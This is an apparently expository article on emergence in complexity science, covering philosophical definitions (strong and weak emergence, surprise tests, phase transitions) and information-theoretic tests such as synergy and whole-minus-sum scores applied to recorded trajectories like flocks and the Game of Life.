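# Emergence in complexity science: definitions and tests on observed trajectories

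## What emergence is, and what a recorded trajectory contains

Emergence occurs when a system of many interacting parts has properties or behaviour that the parts taken separately do not have or do not account for. It is central to complexity science, the study of systems such as economies, brains and ant colonies. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a survey of fields from physics to sociology, finds no consensus on what the word means or why it matters.

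A flock of birds is the usual first example of emergence. In Craig Reynolds's computer model of flocking, each simulated bird follows three rules: it flies towards the centre of the flock, moves away from its closest neighbour, and aligns its heading with the birds around it. The program does not specify the flock's path or how the flock parts and closes again around an obstacle. Complexity scientists call this coordinated movement emergent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, list flocking among their standard cases, with the three rules as the local mechanism and coordinated avoidance of objects as the property of the whole.

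The other stock example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells, each either live or dead, that all update together. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, after four updates, reappears one cell further along a diagonal. The glider is emergent because it persists as a shape and travels across the grid, while the cells that compose it change and each cell only switches on and off in place. Enthusiasts have catalogued what happens when such shapes collide, so they can look up the result of a collision without applying the rule cell by cell.

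### From Lewes to complexity science

The term dates from 1875, when the English writer George Henry Lewes, in *Resultants and Emergents*, distinguished two kinds of effect. A resultant is the sum or difference of its causes, as a planet's orbit combines its motion along the tangent with its motion towards the sun. An emergent is unlike its causes, as water is unlike oxygen and hydrogen, and nobody can trace what each cause contributed to it. Lewes thought that a mathematical formula might one day express the hidden process, but that water had to count as an emergent until then, so on his view the label depends partly on what chemists do not yet know.

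In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, the philosopher C. D. Broad (1925) called a property emergent if the parts determine it but nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from how the parts behave elsewhere. A clock's behavior is not emergent in this sense, because someone who has never seen a clock can work it out from the arrangement of the springs and wheels and the general laws of mechanics. Broad thought the properties of silver chloride were emergent. They were "completely determined" by silver and chlorine, since the same elements in the same arrangement always yield them, but chemists could learn them only by studying silver chloride.

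Chemistry proved to be a poor example of emergence, because quantum mechanics explained chemical bonding within a few years. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* reports that enthusiasm for emergence then declined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* dates the revival to the 1970s, with the study of non-linear complex systems.

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson gave emergence a form that working scientists could accept. He agreed that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that a physicist could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, some thirty years before they explained it. Complexity science has largely kept Anderson's position and added a requirement about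 description. For Krakauer and colleagues, the minimum sign of emergence is a shorter description of the system, using fewer and coarser variables, that still predicts its behavior. Their model case is fluid dynamics, which forecasts a flow from bulk quantities without following any molecule.

### Three claims that share the word

Much of the disagreement comes from people who are making different claims and would need different evidence for them.

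McKenzie's own definition is that a property of a system is emergent if the individual parts do not have it. Shininess is an emergent property of a piece of gold, for example, because a gold atom is not shiny. McKenzie excludes mass, volume and charge, which simply add up. Some such exclusion is necessary, because otherwise a table's weight would count as emergent, since no part of the table has that weight. The definition is clear but awkward to apply to flocks. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) looks for emergence in Reynolds's model by tracking the flock's centre of mass. This is an average of positions, which makes it a resultant by Lewes's test, and each bird has a position too, so if anything about the centre of mass is emergent, it must be the way it moves.

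By emergence, other writers mean that something new appears over time. The biologist C. Lloyd Morgan used the word this way in the Gifford Lectures' *Lecture I. Emergence*, with life, mind and reflective thought as his chief examples. A more modest modern example is scattered birds forming a flock. To support such a claim, an observer compares earlier and later parts of the same recording. If the birds were already flocking when the recording began, it would not be evidence of this kind of emergence, however coordinated they were.

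A third group uses "emergence" to mean that a property appears as a system gets larger. Anderson gives the example of ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule that turns itself inside out about thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed the flip at a measurable rate in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still. A sugar molecule of about forty atoms never flips, so it stays in one orientation even though the underlying laws favour neither. The "emergent abilities" of large language models fit this usage. Krakauer and colleagues cite a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. They object that a sudden jump is neither what complexity scientists mean by emergence nor a requirement for it. Testing a claim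 about size requires measurements of several systems of different sizes, so a recording of a single system cannot settle it.

Researchers test the claim about wholes and parts on recordings by checking whether a quantity computed from the whole system carries information about the future that no part carries on its own.

### Parts, trajectories and macro variables

A part, or micro variable, is a component whose state is recorded. A trajectory is the record of all the parts' states at successive times. Rosas and colleagues describe each simulated bird by three numbers, two for its position and one for its heading, so a flock of ten gives thirty numbers per time step. Their 15-by-15 Game of Life board gives 225 zeros and ones per time step. X<sub>t</sub> usually denotes the state of all the parts at time t.

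A trajectory contains only the states that the system visited, not the rules it followed. It also covers very little of what the system could do. The small board has 2<sup>225</sup> possible states, about 5 × 10<sup>67</sup>, and a run of a thousand updates visits at most 1,001 of them.

A macro variable, V, is a quantity computed from the states of all or many parts. The centre of mass is one example. For the Game of Life, Rosas and colleagues use a list of the types of glider-like object on the board, regardless of their positions.

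Such quantities supervene on the parts, which means that V cannot differ unless something about the parts differs. In the statistical version of this condition used by Rosas and colleagues, V adds nothing to any prediction of the parts' future once their complete present state is known. Whether the condition holds depends on what was recorded. Rosas and colleagues also studied a macaque reaching for objects, with 64 electrodes on its brain and a camera recording its wrist. The wrist's position does not supervene on the electrode readings, because the electrodes miss much of what moves an arm. They therefore used a statistical model to predict wrist position from the readings and took that prediction as V, which supervenes on the readings by construction.

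Supervenience makes emergence look paradoxical, because if the birds fix everything about the flock, the flock seems to have nothing to add. The best-known version of this objection, by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, is about minds and brains, but the same argument can be made about birds. Suppose the shape of a flock now seems to bring about its shape a second later. The later shape exists only because the birds have by then taken up certain positions, so the earlier shape can cause it only by causing those positions. But the birds' present positions and headings are already enough to cause them. Unless the later positions have two complete causes, the earlier shape contributes nothing.

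The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can accept the argument if they think a flock's effect on a bird is just the combined effect of the other birds. But the argument is a problem for anyone who wants to quantify what the whole contributes, because the definition of supervenience seems to guarantee that the answer is zero. Understanding how researchers get a different answer requires a way to measure prediction.

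### Information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log<sub>2</sub> p(x),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If Y comes later in time than X, this is time-delayed mutual information, the basic quantity in most of the tests.

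Take a single bit that keeps its value from one step to the next with probability 0.9 and flips with probability 0.1. Over a long run it spends half its time at 0 and half at 1, so without further knowledge the uncertainty about its next value is 1 bit. For someone who knows its present value, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

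If a bit is equally often 0 and 1 and keeps its value nine times in ten, its present value gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits of information about the next value. Always guessing "no change" will be right nine times in ten, yet almost half the uncertainty remains. A bit that flips nine times in ten also scores 0.53 bits, because its next value is just as predictable. Over two steps, the original bit ends where it began with probability 0.82 and the score drops to 0.32 bits, so a time-delayed score is hard to interpret unless the delay is given.

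### Redundancy, unique information and synergy

The information carried by several parts can be redundant, synergistic or unique. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, explain this with a pair of eyes. The colour of an object is still visible with either eye closed, so the eyes carry that information redundantly. Information about depth from stereo vision is synergistic because it needs both eyes together. Unique information is available from only one source.

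Examples with bits make the distinction exact. In the table, two sources X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> predict a target Y, and X<sub>1</sub> is a fair coin flip in every case. Exclusive-or gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

| How the target arises | Bits from X<sub>1</sub> alone | Bits from X<sub>2</sub> alone | Bits from both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
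| X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> and Y are copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 redundant |
| Y copies X<sub>1</sub>; X<sub>2</sub> is an unrelated coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 unique to X<sub>1</sub> |
| Exclusive-or; X<sub>2</sub> is an independent fair coin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 synergistic |
| Exclusive-or; X<sub>2</sub> is independent and equals 1 one time in ten | 0.53 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 unique to X<sub>1</sub>, 0.47 synergistic |

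The last two rows have the same rule. When X<sub>2</sub> is nearly always 0, Y nearly always equals X<sub>1</sub>, so X<sub>1</sub> alone predicts Y well. Synergy therefore depends on both the mechanism and how the inputs behaved during the recording.

These examples have clear answers because so many of their values are zero or one. In general, an analyst can measure three quantities (the information from each source and from both together) but wants four (the redundancy, two unique portions and the synergy). If Y is 1 only when both of two fair coins are 1, each coin gives 0.31 bits about Y and the pair gives 0.81. Those figures are compatible with any redundancy from 0 to 0.31 bits, and with any synergy from 0.19 to 0.50. Partial information decomposition is the family of methods that add a definition, usually of redundancy, so that all four quantities can be calculated. Researchers have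 proposed several such definitions, which give different results.

Rosas and colleagues use synergy to answer the paradox. One of their examples is a row of bits whose parity, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even, tends to persist. At each step, with a fixed probability, here 0.9, the system picks a new row at random from all those with the same parity as the last. Otherwise it picks from those with the opposite parity. The parity is then the persistent bit of the earlier calculation, and its present value gives 0.53 bits of information about its next value. No single bit in the row gives any information about the next parity or about any bit in the next row. The complete row gives 0.53 bits about the next row, the same as the parity alone.

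So the parity adds nothing to the parts taken jointly, as supervenience requires, but adds 0.53 bits to the parts taken one at a time. The number is positive because V is compared with the parts separately. Rosas and colleagues instead attribute the solution to time, since supervenience relates the whole to the parts at one moment and emergence concerns what the whole predicts about later moments. But the difference in time would not be enough, because the complete present state already contains everything V could contribute to a forecast. Comparing V with separate parts is a reasonable way to analyze a recording, but it doesn't affect Kim's argument, which compared the whole with the complete physical state.

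### Prediction and intervention

Rosas and colleagues call their subject "causal emergence", but everything above concerns prediction, which does not establish causation. Suppose two birds copy the turns of a third that the camera misses, one immediately and the other a second later. In the recording, the quicker bird's turns perfectly predict the slower bird's. If an experimenter steered the quicker bird by coin toss, the slower bird would not respond, and the mutual information between their turns would fall to zero.

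Under the definition of causation named after the economist Clive Granger, one variable causes another if its past improves forecasts of the other. Under the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, one variable causes another if setting the first from outside, an operation written do(), changes the second. Mediano and colleagues hold that their formulas work with either definition because they need only a joint distribution of present and future states. If that distribution comes from passive recording, "causal" should generally be read as "predictive". They add that the two readings coincide when the data include every relevant variable, which is easy to arrange in the Game of Life but hard to guarantee for a flock filmed from the ground.

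Intervention can change the measured values even when no variables are hidden. If an experimenter sets X<sub>2</sub> by flipping a fair coin, the system changes from the case in the table's fourth row to the case in its third. The synergy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, although the rule that produces Y has not changed.

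## Weak and strong emergence, and what evidence each would need

Redundancy and synergy are properties of a probability distribution, so an analyst with enough data can estimate them. Most definitions of emergence instead depend on facts such as what a person who knew the system's laws could deduce, or how the system would behave at another temperature. A recording of one run may provide little evidence about whether a system meets those definitions.

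### Strong emergence: not deducible even in principle

On Broad's definition, nobody could deduce an emergent property of a whole from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation and in other arrangements. Even what Broad called a mathematical archangel, who can do any calculation and see atoms directly, could not deduce it.

*Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) defines a high-level phenomenon as strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Gliders in the Game of Life do not qualify, since they follow from the rule and the starting cells. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain could still not deduce what it is like to see red. Broad had made much the same argument about ammonia. If chemistry is mechanical, a mathematical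 archangel could work out the structure of the molecule and its effects on the nose and nerves, but not how ammonia smells.

Neither argument relies on a recording. Electrodes on a brain register voltages, not the experience in question. *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, by Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, reaches the same conclusion by a different route. It is also deductive, and starts from the theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

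A recording might still seem to support strong emergence if it showed that the parts fail to predict the whole. Suppose a film shows a flock that veers left or right whenever it bunches tightly, and nobody can predict which way from the recorded positions and headings. The film would look the same if tightly bunched flocks had a law of their own, if the direction depended on wind that the camera does not record, or if each bird followed an ordinary rule about its neighbours that nobody has worked out.

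Every finite recording has a micro law that fits it perfectly. If no complete state of the parts occurs twice with different successors, a table listing each state and its successor is such a law. If one does, the analyst can add an unrecorded variable that counts the time steps, which makes every state different, and the table works again. Such a table explains nothing and would be useless on the next recording, but it means that a failure to predict, however thorough the attempt, cannot show that no micro law exists.

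Chalmers also describes a kind of strong emergence that would affect behaviour, in which the ordinary laws fail and special laws apply when the parts fall into certain configurations. For example, every cell on a Life board might follow Conway's rule, except for one corner cell that flips whenever the board has exactly 100 live cells. An experimenter who had learned the rule from small patterns would find that it broke down on the full board, but could also describe the corner cell as following a complicated rule with the whole board as its neighbourhood. Chalmers concedes that new laws of this kind could make the low level complete again, but replies that the simpler laws, which ignore the configuration, would still be incomplete. So the disagreement is about which laws count as low-level, and more data from the board would not settle it.

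Evidence against strong emergence is easier to get than evidence for it. Deriving a property from laws established on other systems refutes the claim that it is strongly emergent, as happened with the chemical bond. A positive case would need measurements of the parts in isolation and in other combinations, which a recording of one whole does not contain. It would also need an argument that no law of composition could derive the property from those measurements. Broad himself accepted that nobody can conclusively rule out a hidden microscopic structure.

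In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau takes strong emergence to involve causal powers of the whole that nothing about the parts explains. His main objection is that he finds no evidence that such powers play any role in contemporary science, though he would accept them if the evidence were good enough. A defender can answer that consciousness, the one good candidate, is a poor place to look for such evidence. Chalmers leaves open the possibility that consciousness has no effect on the physical level, in which case a brain's activity would be the same with or without it.

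### Weak emergence: derivable only by simulation

Bedau's own proposal accepts that the behaviour of the whole is deducible and concerns how the deduction must go. Take a property that the whole has and that a single part could not have. It is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the micro facts, but only by simulation. The micro facts are the rule for the parts, their states and positions, and any outside influences or chance events. A simulation works out the state of the parts step by step until the property appears. The alternative is a short-cut, such as a formula that gives the state at step one million directly. (Chalmers uses "weak emergence" differently, for high-level truths that are merely unexpected given the low-level principles.)

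In a system that Bedau calls Spreading Life, a dead cell comes to life if any of its eight neighbours is live, and live cells never die. A single live cell becomes a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells after t updates, so we can calculate without running the system that there are 2,001<sup>2</sup> = 4,004,001 live cells after 1,000 updates. Bedau contrasts this with the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells in Conway's Game of Life. It expands, scattering debris and gliders, and Bedau holds that the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. The growth stops after 1,103 updates, leaving still and blinking shapes in a region of 51 by 109 cells. The end of the growth is therefore weakly emergent.

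Whether a short-cut exists depends on the rule, and different rules can produce the same recording. For example, a second board could have cells that do not interact. At each step, every cell would display the next entry in a stored list of zeros and ones copied from the R pentomino's run. The two boards would produce identical recordings, but anyone who knew the second board's lists could look up entry 1,103 without working through the earlier ones. The end of the growth is weakly emergent on Conway's board, if Bedau is right, but not on the second board.

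Even knowing the rule may not be enough to establish weak emergence, because the definition requires that no short-cut exists. Bedau says explicitly that undiscovered short-cuts count, and that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go step by step. A single short-cut therefore refutes weak emergence, but establishing it requires a proof that none exists, however many attempts to find one have failed. Bedau asserts without proof that there is no alternative to running the R pentomino.

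The definition is also only as clear as the line between simulations and short-cuts. A glider on an empty board moves one cell every four updates, so it will have moved exactly a million cells after four million updates. This calculation is a short-cut, so the glider's movement, a stock example of emergence, is not weakly emergent. The verdict on the R pentomino also depends on more than simulation. No finite run can show that its growth never resumes, and people know that it does not because they can reason about the shapes that are left. Bedau answers that weak emergence comes in degrees, ranging from properties that only an infinite simulation could settle to properties that have a short-cut in principle but that people have to simulate in practice. This is sensible, but it does not give a tester a yes or no answer.

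Regular behaviour at the level of the whole is a harder problem for weak emergence. Thorén and Gerlee (2010), in *Weak Emergence and Complexity*, point out that the systems people call emergent usually have law-like patterns at that level, which look like short-cuts for predicting what the system will do. If so, weak emergence might apply only to chaotic systems with no macro level worth describing. Bedau's answer depends on how people learn the pattern. In 3-3 Life, a variant in which birth and survival both require exactly three live neighbours, every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few still or blinking shapes at most. After watching enough runs, anyone can predict that the next pattern will not grow for ever. Bedau still counts the absence of growth as weakly emergent, because this prediction generalises from observation, whereas a derivation has to follow with certainty from the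 micro facts.

The answer does not work where someone has derived the macro law from the micro rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, did this for one-dimensional cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its nearest neighbours. They replaced the detailed row with a coarser one and looked for a new rule that used only the coarse values. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) sets out the condition that the new rule must meet. If F is the original rule, run for as many steps as one coarse step covers, C is the coarse-graining and G is the new rule, then for every starting row x

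G(C(x)) = C(F(x)).

Coarse-graining first and then applying the new rule gives the same result as running the original and coarse-graining the outcome. Israeli and Goldenfeld found such rules even for automata that are computationally irreducible, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for systems whose outcome no calculation can reach faster than the system itself. One of these automata, rule 110, can perform any computation, yet its coarse version is simple and predictable. Bedau equates weak emergence with computational irreducibility, so an automaton's details can be weakly emergent even when its coarse features are not. Weak emergence is therefore a claim about a particular property, and evidence for one property does not carry over to another. With recorded data, analysts can test only a statistical version of the coarse-graining condition, in which the macro variable's past predicts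 its future without information about the parts.

### Compressibility as a repair

Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that Bedau's definition can count noise as emergent. Simulation may be the only way to derive a patternless board, but few people would call the board emergent. Berenstain therefore also requires the macrostate to be algorithmically compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than a list of every cell's value. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

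Berenstain's example is a 12-by-12 grid with 28 black cells. Listing every cell takes 144 bits, and Berenstain says that listing only the black cells takes 29. That figure is too low, because identifying one cell among 144 takes just over 7 bits, so listing 28 takes about 200, more than the full grid. The grid can still be compressed to 107 bits, not counting the fixed length of the program that decodes them. There are about 2<sup>98.8</sup> ways to place 28 black cells, so a 99-bit number identifies the right arrangement, and 8 more bits record the number of black cells.

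But this calculation uses only the proportion of black cells. A grid with 28 black cells scattered at random would also pass, so the condition excludes only noise in which black and white are about equally common. The condition is also easy to meet because a simple rule and a simple start generally make later states compressible. "Start with the R pentomino and apply Conway's rule 500 times" is a short description of whatever the board then contains, however disordered it looks. The condition therefore fails to exclude one of the cases behind the objection, the philosopher Paul Humphreys's example of an automaton that turns an ordered state into a random-looking one. Thorén and Gerlee make a related observation about the Mandelbrot set, an intricate shape that gets a low complexity score because a short program draws it.

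Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require checking every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. A file-compression program gives only an upper limit. If it shrinks a recording by more than the length of the decoder, the recording is compressible, but if it does not, a shorter description may still exist. For example, ordinary compression software cannot shrink the binary digits of pi, although a short program can print them.

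Thorén and Gerlee mention computable alternatives such as statistical complexity, the least information about the past needed to make the best possible forecast. Fair coin flips score zero because past flips don't help predict the next one. The bit that keeps its value nine times in ten scores 1 bit because the best forecast depends only on its present value. An analyst can estimate statistical complexity from a long recording, but it measures how predictable the data are, not whether the rule has a short-cut.

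Philosophers also disagree about whether weak emergence is a feature of the world or only of what people can know. Jessica Wilson takes the second view, because a property that people can derive only by simulation may still be nothing over and above the parts. Berenstain replies that some limits on derivation are objective, as in Gödel's proof that no consistent set of axioms that an algorithm can list yields every truth of arithmetic. On either view, the evidence that there is no short-cut around simulation would be the same.

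### A constraint on the whole that no subset shows

*A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety* (Bar-Yam, 2004) uses "strong emergence" to mean a constraint on the whole system that no subset of its parts shows. Data can reveal such a constraint. The paper's example is three bits that always include an odd number of ones, which leaves four of the eight possible states: 100, 010, 001 and 111. Each bit is 1 half the time, and each pair takes its four combinations equally often, as independent coin flips would, but any two bits determine the third.

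Bar-Yam measures this by sorting information according to how many parts share it. In the three-bit system:

- No bit has any information that the other two lack, which contributes 0.
- Each of the three pairs shares 1 bit once the third bit is known, which contributes 3.
- The three together contribute −1, because any two share nothing until the third is known and 1 bit afterwards.

The total is 2 bits, as it should be for four equally likely states. Multiscale variety, V(k), adds up the contributions from groups of k or more parts, which gives 2, 2 and −1 for k = 1, 2 and 3. Bar-Yam treats negative and oscillating values as a sign of a constraint on the whole. For ten bits with an odd number of ones, V(k) oscillates between −126 and 126, although the system holds only 9 bits of information.

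One snapshot cannot reveal the constraint, because three independent coins show an odd number of heads half the time. Repeated observations can reveal it, because independent coins would show an odd number ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. An observer who does not know which bits belong together needs more data. Twenty bits form about a million groups, and in ten observations of independent coins, about 2,000 of those groups would look constrained by chance, with a number of heads that is always odd or always even. With forty observations, there would almost certainly be none.

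These figures assume that the observations are independent, but successive states of a trajectory are not. If exactly two bits flip at every step, for example, the number of ones stays odd if it started odd and even if it started even. A recording of one run might therefore show an odd number of ones in every state, but a second run from another starting point could break that pattern. Several runs are needed to distinguish a constraint on the system from an effect of one run's starting state.

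Interventions also help. Bar-Yam notes that if someone tries to force a change on the system, two bits can flip but not one or three. This would baffle an experimenter who can see only some of the bits, because the same push on the same bit would sometimes work and sometimes fail, depending on what happened to an unrecorded bit.

The three-bit system probably does not count as strong emergence by Broad's standard. A designer can build it by letting two bits vary freely and computing the third from them, and anyone who knows the design can deduce the constraint. Bar-Yam calls it strong emergence because the constraint is not found in the parts or in interactions between pairs of them, and arises when the environment selects which states are allowed. This is a claim about which observations reveal the constraint, and it can be true even of a system that is fully understood.

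Pure cases may also be rare outside computing. Bar-Yam's main social example is an organisation with a fixed total budget, in which one group can gain only if another loses. But subsets of the organisation also show traces of this constraint. If four members each gain or lose one unit and the total change is zero, a given pair both gain one time in six, compared with one time in four if the members were independent. Bar-Yam acknowledges that the subsets of such systems are also constrained, and that the oscillations are smaller.

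### Phase transitions

Many physicists take phase transitions as their model of emergence. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) gives a general definition similar to that of Krakauer and colleagues, based on a coarser description that still predicts. But the clearest examples have an order parameter, which is a macro variable that is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other, and a control parameter, which moves the system between the phases. In a fridge magnet, the order parameter is the magnetisation, or net alignment of the electron spins, and the control parameter is temperature. The magnetisation disappears above about 450°C. Below that temperature, the spins align in one direction even though the underlying laws favour none, which physicists call symmetry breaking.

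Networks provide an example with simpler mathematics. Take N points and link each pair with the same probability. The control parameter is c, the average number of links per point, and the order parameter σ is the fraction of points in the largest connected cluster. In a very large network, a point is outside this cluster only if none of its neighbours is inside, which leads to

σ = 1 − e<sup>−cσ</sup>.

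If c is 1 or less, the only solution is σ = 0. At c = 1.5 the largest cluster contains 58% of the points, and at c = 2 it contains 80%.

One network gives one point on this curve. A finite network also has no perfectly sharp threshold, since its largest cluster's share of the network is never zero. At c = 1 the size of that cluster is roughly proportional to N<sup>2/3</sup>, so its share falls tenfold when N grows a thousandfold. Above the threshold the share levels off as N grows, and below it the share shrinks much faster than at c = 1. Locating the transition therefore requires several values of c and several sizes of network.

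A sudden change is weak evidence of collective behaviour unless it is compared across systems of different sizes. A thousand separate thermostats that all switch at 20°C will produce a sharp jump in a graph of how many are on, although none of them affects any other. The average curve is just as steep for ten thermostats as for ten thousand, whereas it gets steeper as the system grows when interactions produce the transition.

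Macro variables are also noisy in small systems. Rizi gives the relative fluctuation in the temperature of a gas of N particles as 1/√N, which is negligible for the molecules in a room but is 10% for 100 particles and 32% for ten. Many flocks and most groups of robots are in this size range.

As a system approaches the critical point of a continuous transition, quantities such as the distance over which its parts are correlated grow without limit. Each follows a power law, whose power is called a critical exponent. Because very different systems, such as magnets and liquids, can have the same exponents, matching exponents are good evidence for a type of transition but weak evidence for a particular mechanism.

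Much of what people call emergent is not a phase transition. Rizi agrees that symmetry breaking underlies only some emergent behaviour and that the origin of life does not fit this pattern neatly. The absence of a transition is therefore not evidence against emergence in other senses.

### The designer's surprise

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, put an observer into the definition. They wanted a common standard for artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems in software, robots and other media, because they thought its researchers used "emergence" too freely. Their test has three conditions:

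- **Design.** Someone has built the system by describing local interactions in one language, L<sub>1</sub>.
- **Observation.** An observer who knows the design describes the system's global behaviour in a different language, L<sub>2</sub>.
- **Surprise.** The link between the two is not obvious to the observer.

Langton's ant passes Ronald and colleagues' test of emergence. It is a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells. It turns left on a black cell and right on a white one, and switches the colour of each cell it lands on. Eventually it starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip that extends indefinitely in one direction. A wall-following robot fails the test. Its designer had given it only two behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, and the roboticist Luc Steels had called the result emergent. Ronald and colleagues disagree because anyone who knows the two behaviours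 can easily work out that the robot will follow walls.

Reynolds's simulated birds are a difficult case for a test of emergence based on surprise. Ronald and colleagues accept that the birds' flocking was emergent in 1987, but suggest that it may no longer be, since its wide use in computer graphics has removed the surprise. The birds fly just as they did before, so no recording of them could show whether their flocking is still emergent. Ronald and colleagues defend their test as a practical way to label artificial systems, modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, and not a rigorous definition. They also give little weight to first reactions, and judge surprise by how hard it remains, after some thought, to connect the design with the behaviour.

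That makes the test less arbitrary, and sometimes brings it close to Bedau's. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) judge that neural networks that recognise handwriting pass the test, because an observer who knows every connection weight still cannot fully explain how the network classifies a new input, or predict the result without doing the exact computation. They propose that companies test a product more strictly before selling it if it is labelled emergent. To apply the test fairly, an investigator would want several people who know the design to write down their predictions before seeing the system run.

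### Counting the statistical behaviours

Berger (2026), in *Emergence in dynamical systems*, uses the word for a mathematical quantity that makes no reference to parts. The setting is a space of states and a rule f that takes each state to the next. Starting from x, the system visits x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on, a sequence called the orbit of x. The empirical measure e<sub>n</sub>(x) gives the share of the first n steps that the orbit spends in each region of the space. The emergence of the system at precision ε is the smallest number N of probability distributions ν<sub>1</sub>, …, ν<sub>N</sub> for which

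lim sup<sub>n→∞</sub> ∫ min<sub>i</sub> d(e<sub>n</sub>(x), ν<sub>i</sub>) dμ(x) < ε.

Here μ is the distribution of starting points, and d is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. So N is the length of the shortest list of long-run behaviours that includes a close match for most orbits. Berger calls emergence high if N grows faster than any power of 1/ε as ε approaches zero.

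If almost every starting point in a chaotic system leads to the same long-run statistics, one distribution is enough at any precision, so N = 1. If instead every point on a line of length 1 stays where it is, each has its own long-run behaviour, and the best list of N positions leaves an average error of 1/(4N). At a precision of ε = 0.01, the list needs 26 entries. The motionless system therefore has a higher N than the chaotic one, though its emergence is not high in Berger's sense because N grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

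This result is strange under the usual meaning of emergence. Berger acknowledges that mathematicians interpret the word differently, and intends the quantity as a measure of statistical complexity. This measure sets a lower limit on the time and memory a computer needs to approximate the system's statistics, so high emergence makes a full statistical description infeasible in practice. Berger conjectures that high emergence is typical in many classes of smooth systems, and reports several partial results, including one with Dmitry Turaev for symplectic maps, which describe mechanical systems without friction.

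A single trajectory gives a single empirical measure. Long runs from many starting points allow an estimate of N at a fixed precision ε, but whether emergence is high depends on what happens as ε approaches zero, and only a proof from the rule can settle that. On a finite Game of Life board, emergence is never high, because every run ends in a cycle and there are finitely many cycles. N is still relevant to tests for emergence in other senses, because if different starting points lead to different long-run statistics, a result from one recording may not hold for the next recording of the same system.

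### Evidence required for each definition

| Definition | Evidence required | One trajectory | Many runs | Interventions | The rule itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong emergence | An argument that no law learned from the parts elsewhere could yield the property | No | No | Tests of the parts in isolation and in other arrangements can help to refute it | A derivation refutes it |
| Weak emergence | A proof that there is no short-cut to the property | No | Can suggest a short-cut to look for | Can help to identify the rule | Yes, with a proof |
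| Weak emergence with compressibility | The same proof, and a description of the macrostate shorter than the full list | Can show compressibility only | Can show compressibility only | Can help to identify the rule | Yes, with a proof |
| Constraint on the whole | Frequencies of the joint states of all the parts and of every subset | Only if the run samples all the allowed states and does not depend on its start | Yes | Yes, by forcing parts to change | Yes |
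| Phase transition | The order parameter at many settings of the control parameter, in systems of several sizes | No | Only if they cover different settings and sizes | Yes, by varying the control parameter at several sizes | Yes, by calculation or simulation |
| Surprise test | The design, a description of the global behaviour, and the reactions of observers who know the design | No | No | No | Necessary, but the observers decide |
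| Number of statistical behaviours | Long-run statistics from most starting points, at ever finer precision | No | An estimate at a fixed precision | Only to set the starting points | Yes, with a proof |

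## Choosing the parts, the macro variable, the time step and the estimator

Some tests on recordings compare how well a whole and its parts predict the future. Before running one, an analyst must decide what counts as a part, which macro variable to test, how far ahead to predict, and how to estimate information from a limited number of samples. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that the theory leaves most of these choices open, and any of them can change the result.

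Many examples below use the whole-minus-sum score, Ψ. This is the macro variable's information about its own future, minus the sum of each part's information about that future. Analysts treat a positive Ψ as evidence of emergence.

### What counts as a part

In the earlier parity example, with a row of two bits, Ψ is 0.53 bits because neither bit alone predicts the next parity. Suppose we instead record whether the two bits differ and the value of the second bit. This record contains the same information, because the two variables together determine the first bit. But the parity is now one of the parts, so that part predicts the next parity as well as the macro variable does, and Ψ is zero.

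Rosas and colleagues therefore speak of emergence only relative to a given division into parts. Mediano and colleagues defend this as a feature of the theory, because a claim about parts and wholes ought to change when the parts do. This is a good defence when the parts are obvious, as birds in a flock are, but a less reassuring one when the recording equipment determines them.

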